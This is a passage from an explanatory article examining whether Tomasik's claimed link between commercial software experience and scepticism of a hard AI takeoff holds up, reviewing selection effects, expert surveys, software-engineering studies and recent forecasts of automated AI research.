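Including the examples behind Tomasik's hunch can have a large effect on the correlation. If he had sorted 16 people into high and low on each axis, with eight in each group, four examples that all fitted the hunch would make r −0.25 even if the other twelve people showed no relationship. With eight such examples, r would be −0.50, right at the threshold. Tomasik said there were a few examples, but not how many or who they were.

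Tomasik defended the rest of the sample by saying he had chosen people only by whether their data were clear. This fairly answers the charge that he went looking for people who fitted the pattern, but it doesn't make the sample neutral. People with firm views are easier to place than undecided people, and people who have said nothing about takeoff can't appear at all.

Differences in who speaks up could create the pattern even if Tomasik did nothing to bias the chart. Suppose that experience and takeoff views are unrelated, so that the four combinations of high and low are equally common. Suppose also that people get noticed either for predicting something dramatic or for having a long record in software. People with neither would be missing, and r among the rest would be −0.50. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. But the chart includes a few people with neither, such as Christiano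 and Danaylov, which limits how much this effect can explain. If half of the missing group were present, r would weaken to about −0.17.

The people Tomasik added after January 2015 offer a slightly fairer test, since he had already published the pattern by then. They probably include Gates and Altman, neither of whom clearly fits the pattern.

The person who had proposed the neuroscience comparison eventually conceded that the correlation "doesn't say much", partly because experts had a poor record of predicting AI. The critic had already said that a real relationship between experience and disbelief would change their mind.

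### Telling the explanations apart

The first test is whether the link appears in a much larger group, chosen without regard to anyone's views. If it doesn't, the way Tomasik selected people probably explains the whole pattern. If it does, the next step is to compare people of similar age in the same community who have spent different amounts of time building software. If the link disappears in that comparison, it probably came from age or community, though software experience may have led some people to join their community.

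Even if the link passed both tests, it would not show whether the veterans were wise or short-sighted, because either trait would lead them to expect a slower takeoff. Only accuracy can distinguish the two explanations. In 2014 nobody could score takeoff forecasts, so the evidence has to come from experienced people's other predictions, such as how long their own projects will take, and from whether those predictions improve with practice.

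## Evidence on experience, forecasts and takeoff

Tomasik pointed readers of his chart to a survey of AI experts that included a question about takeoff. Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent the questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and reported the 170 replies in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Nick Bostrom also appears on the chart. The recipients came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

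They asked everyone to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

On average, respondents gave a 19% chance to a takeoff of under 2 years and a 62% chance to one within 30 years. That leaves 43% for a takeoff of between 2 and 30 years, and 38% for a longer one or none at all. Tomasik's "at least years if not decades" mostly falls in the 2-to-30-year range.

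Two years is a generous limit for a hard takeoff. Someone who expected a takeoff in Tegmark's "hours or seconds" and someone who expected one in 18 months, which is close to what Goertzel called "semi-hard", would both give a high probability. A takeoff within days is also a takeoff within two years, so consistent respondents could not have given the fastest takeoffs a higher probability than these figures. The question also leaves out competition between projects.

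### Tomasik's calculation

To compare these experts with the people on his chart, Tomasik used the mean of 19% and the standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the answers followed a normal curve, about 15.9% of respondents would have given a probability above 43%, which is one standard deviation above the mean. He thought this result largely matched his chart, or perhaps leaned even further towards a soft takeoff.

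He added that the answers probably didn't follow a normal curve, and in fact they can't have. The share of such a curve below zero is

Φ((0 − 19) / 24) = Φ(−0.79) ≈ 0.21

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. About one respondent in five would have given a negative probability. A normal curve also has the same mean and median, whereas here the mean was almost twice the median, because some high answers pulled it up.

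If we don't assume a normal curve, only that all answers lie between 0 and 100%, then a median of 10%, a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 24 points are compatible with anything from about 3% to more than a third of respondents being above 43%. 43% is also an odd threshold, since someone who gives that answer still thinks a two-year takeoff is less likely than not. With a threshold of 50%, Tomasik's own method would put about 10% of respondents above it.

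A later survey better supports his conclusion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after it could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was again 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Without any assumption about the shape of the curve, this shows that about three quarters of these researchers gave a two-year takeoff a chance of 25% or less.

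*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that repeated the question. About 280 of the 2,778 researchers who responded were asked it.

| Who answered | When | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 2012–13 | 15% | 90% | Müller and Bostrom |
| Philosophy and theory of AI participants | 2012–13 | 10% | 60% | Müller and Bostrom |
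| Greek AI researchers | 2012–13 | 5% | 55% | Müller and Bostrom |
| Most cited AI authors | 2012–13 | 5% | 50% | Müller and Bostrom |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | 10% | 50% | Grace and colleagues |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | 10% | 60% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 10% | 60% | Grace and colleagues |

Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, but their two-year answer about takeoff stayed at 10%. This is good evidence that people can treat the arrival date and the speed of takeoff as separate questions.

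But researchers sounded much more open to fast change when asked a different question. In 2023 about 300 of them considered the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Tenfold faster progress is different from AI that is vastly better than people, and five years is longer than two. Still, the same researcher could look like a believer or a sceptic on Tomasik's axis, depending on which question they had addressed.

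### Experience within the surveys

None of these surveys compares views on takeoff with years spent on commercial software, so none tests Tomasik's pattern directly. The closest evidence is the table's breakdown by group. The most cited authors, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as senior and older than the average academic, gave lower odds of a fast takeoff than the AGI conference participants did. This fits Tomasik's chart if seniority is a fair substitute for commercial experience, but it's a poor substitute because Tomasik deliberately left academic work out. The comparison is also limited because only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied.

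The other groups fit the chart less well. Most participants at the AGI conference did technical work, unlike most at the philosophy conference. If such work made people doubt a hard takeoff, the AGI group should have been more sceptical, but it gave higher odds of one. The AGI group stood out for its commitment to pursuing general intelligence directly, which suggests that people's community influenced their forecasts more than hands-on work did.

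Grace and colleagues tested seniority more carefully, but only against the date of human-level AI. They measured it as years since starting a PhD and used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. One standard deviation more seniority went with timelines about 10% longer, with an uncertainty range from roughly 15% shorter to 42% longer. They therefore found no clear effect but couldn't rule out a moderate one. The region where researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees mattered far more. Those with degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. In the 2023 survey, time in the field again had no significant effect on expected dates.

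These results are only weak evidence that experience has no effect on views of takeoff, since people can agree about dates and still disagree about takeoff. The samples also contained few people like Horak or Mahoney. The median career among the 2016 respondents was six years, and researchers who did not respond had been in the field longer on average (11.1 years) than those who did (8.6 years).

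More recent interviews point the other way from the chart. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that does AI research. Those at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. If working on commercial systems made people sceptical, one would expect the company researchers to take it less seriously.

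This evidence is limited. The sample included 11 current or former researchers from leading AI companies and nine academics, five of them PhD students. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who expect explosive growth also have a reason to join a company that might cause it. But the result makes it hard to treat "commercial experience" as a single category, because someone may learn very different lessons about takeoff from thirty years of building business software than from three years of training large AI models.

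### Whether experience improves judgement

Knowing a lot about AI hasn't made people good at predicting it. Müller and Bostrom, citing work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague, warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to land about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, some researchers named the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of existing, and others gave the chance that it would exist by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

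Software developers have the advantage of seeing their own projects succeed or fail. To find out what they learn from this, Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird surveyed about 2,500 Microsoft staff for *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* and received 564 replies. Developers usually ranked personal experience as the main source of their strongest opinions, followed by colleagues and managers, with research papers near the bottom.

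The researchers then checked one of these opinions against project records. Developers on an operating system tended to think that teams spread across several locations wrote worse code, while developers on a web service tended to disagree. Each project had about 8,000 developers and 400,000 files. After allowing for things like file size and the number of people working on each file, the researchers found that location made almost no difference to the number of bug fixes in either project, so the operating-system developers were wrong despite their plentiful experience.

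An earlier Microsoft study had found 15% more defects in components that people in several buildings had worked on, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of developers. Someone working on the project would notice the extra defects and could reasonably blame the distance. A veteran who has watched many ambitious projects run late could make the same kind of mistake about AI, by blaming the difficulty of software for delays that were really due to, say, the difficulty of coordinating people.

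However, the operating system had started at Microsoft's headquarters and was less spread out. Devanbu and colleagues suggest that the web-service developers may have been more realistic because they had more experience of distributed work. They also cite strong evidence that experience with a particular project does more to prevent defects than general programming experience. So the right experience may well help, which is a problem for Tomasik's chart because it counts years in any commercial software. The study didn't compare developers' beliefs by years of experience, so it can't show whether veterans judge better than beginners.

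Many of the Microsoft developers believed that more experienced programmers write code with fewer defects. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) tested this using records from a training course. Between 1995 and 2006, 1,356 developers completed the same ten programming tasks, almost all as part of training for working professionals. The researchers compared developers who had at least three years of experience with those who had less. On a rescaled measure of speed, the experienced group had a median of 6 and the novices 5. The medians for defects, where higher is worse, were also 6 and 5. They found no real difference on either measure in a statistical test. Experienced developers using Java and C++ were faster than novices using the same languages, but they made no fewer errors.

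This gives some support to Tomasik's doubt that experience beyond the first few years adds much insight. But each task took about an afternoon and needed only 100 to 200 lines of code, and developers don't learn how the large systems Tomasik and Hanson had in mind go wrong by writing short statistics programs. The course also taught developers to estimate how long their work would take and to explain any difference from the actual time. These skills are much closer to the judgement Tomasik cared about, but Shrikanth and colleagues analysed speed and defects rather than the accuracy of the estimates.

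Forecasts about AI itself can now be scored, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025 progress slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The groups are again divided by forecast date, and one year of ordinary progress may tell us little about who understands what happens after human-level AI.

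### Signs of how takeoff is going

In 2014 Tomasik could only imagine AI systems that help to build their successors. By 2025 researchers were describing how such systems were likely to develop from the tools they already used. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while humans set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects on its own. This closely resembles the gradual shift to self-improvement that Tomasik described.

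Their predictions diverged at the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer. That is roughly where the takeoff on Tomasik's chart begins, so agreement that progress will be gradual up to that point isn't evidence about whether the next stage will be gradual too.

The interviews also cast doubt on Tomasik's reply to Bostrom, which was that companies would deploy each modest gain as it came. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve AI that could speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and that the computing power would be more valuable inside the company. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If the first group is right, a takeoff could be gradual for people inside a company but sudden for everyone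 else, who would have little time to respond.

People who build AI commercially now take part in public work on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic as co-authors. Their participation doesn't mean they expect one. After a workshop in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that automated AI research could bring a major strategic surprise, but the experts disagreed about how likely this was.

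Some forecasters have estimated how likely a moderate version is. METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in "effective compute" would become three times faster by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how developers use it. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The study had only eight specialists and ten superforecasters, so the gap may mean little. Even at triple speed, ten years of progress would take more than three years, far longer than a takeoff in hours.

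Measured progress has sometimes come faster than experts expected. The same organisation tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task was 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so about 84% of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened.

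Developing a model takes much longer than testing it, so Anthropic didn't make all of that progress in 18 days. But outsiders saw the record double in a single step, which is harder to reconcile with Tomasik's tiny steps. The jump is still far short of what he thought a hard takeoff would need. After a few more doublings at that pace, models could complete week-long projects, but takeoff depends more on how much those projects speed up the next model than on how long the tasks are.
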